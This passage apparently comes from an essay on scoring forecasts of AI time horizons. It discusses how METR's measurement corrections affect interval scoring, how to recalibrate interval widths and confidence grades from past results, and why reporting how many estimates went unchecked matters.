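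Measurements also change. METR's correction in March 2026 lowered some 50% horizons by up to 20%. An interval of 12 to 20 hours would contain an original measurement of 14 hours but not a corrected measurement of 11.2 hours. If the claim was about the number METR would publish, the original figure should count, because the estimator had fitted a line to older figures with the same flaw. If the claim was about the capability itself, the corrected figure is better. Publishing both scores is simple. The choice of tasks can matter even more than a correction, as it did for Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was much shorter on METR's private tasks alone.

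After enough results, the evaluator can correct the method. If 90% intervals have contained only 70% of results, the evaluator can reasonably multiply their log width by the factor that would have captured 90% of them. If high-grade and low-grade estimates have been equally accurate, the grades don't distinguish more reliable estimates from less reliable ones, and the rules for assigning them need to change. Both corrections are based on past results, so only later estimates can test them.

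The record should also include estimates that nobody ever checks. Companies may release and submit for testing the models they consider safe and keep the others internal. If so, a good score on the tested models is weaker evidence about the withheld ones. Reporting that 12 of 30 estimates were checked against measurements at least lets readers see how much is missing.
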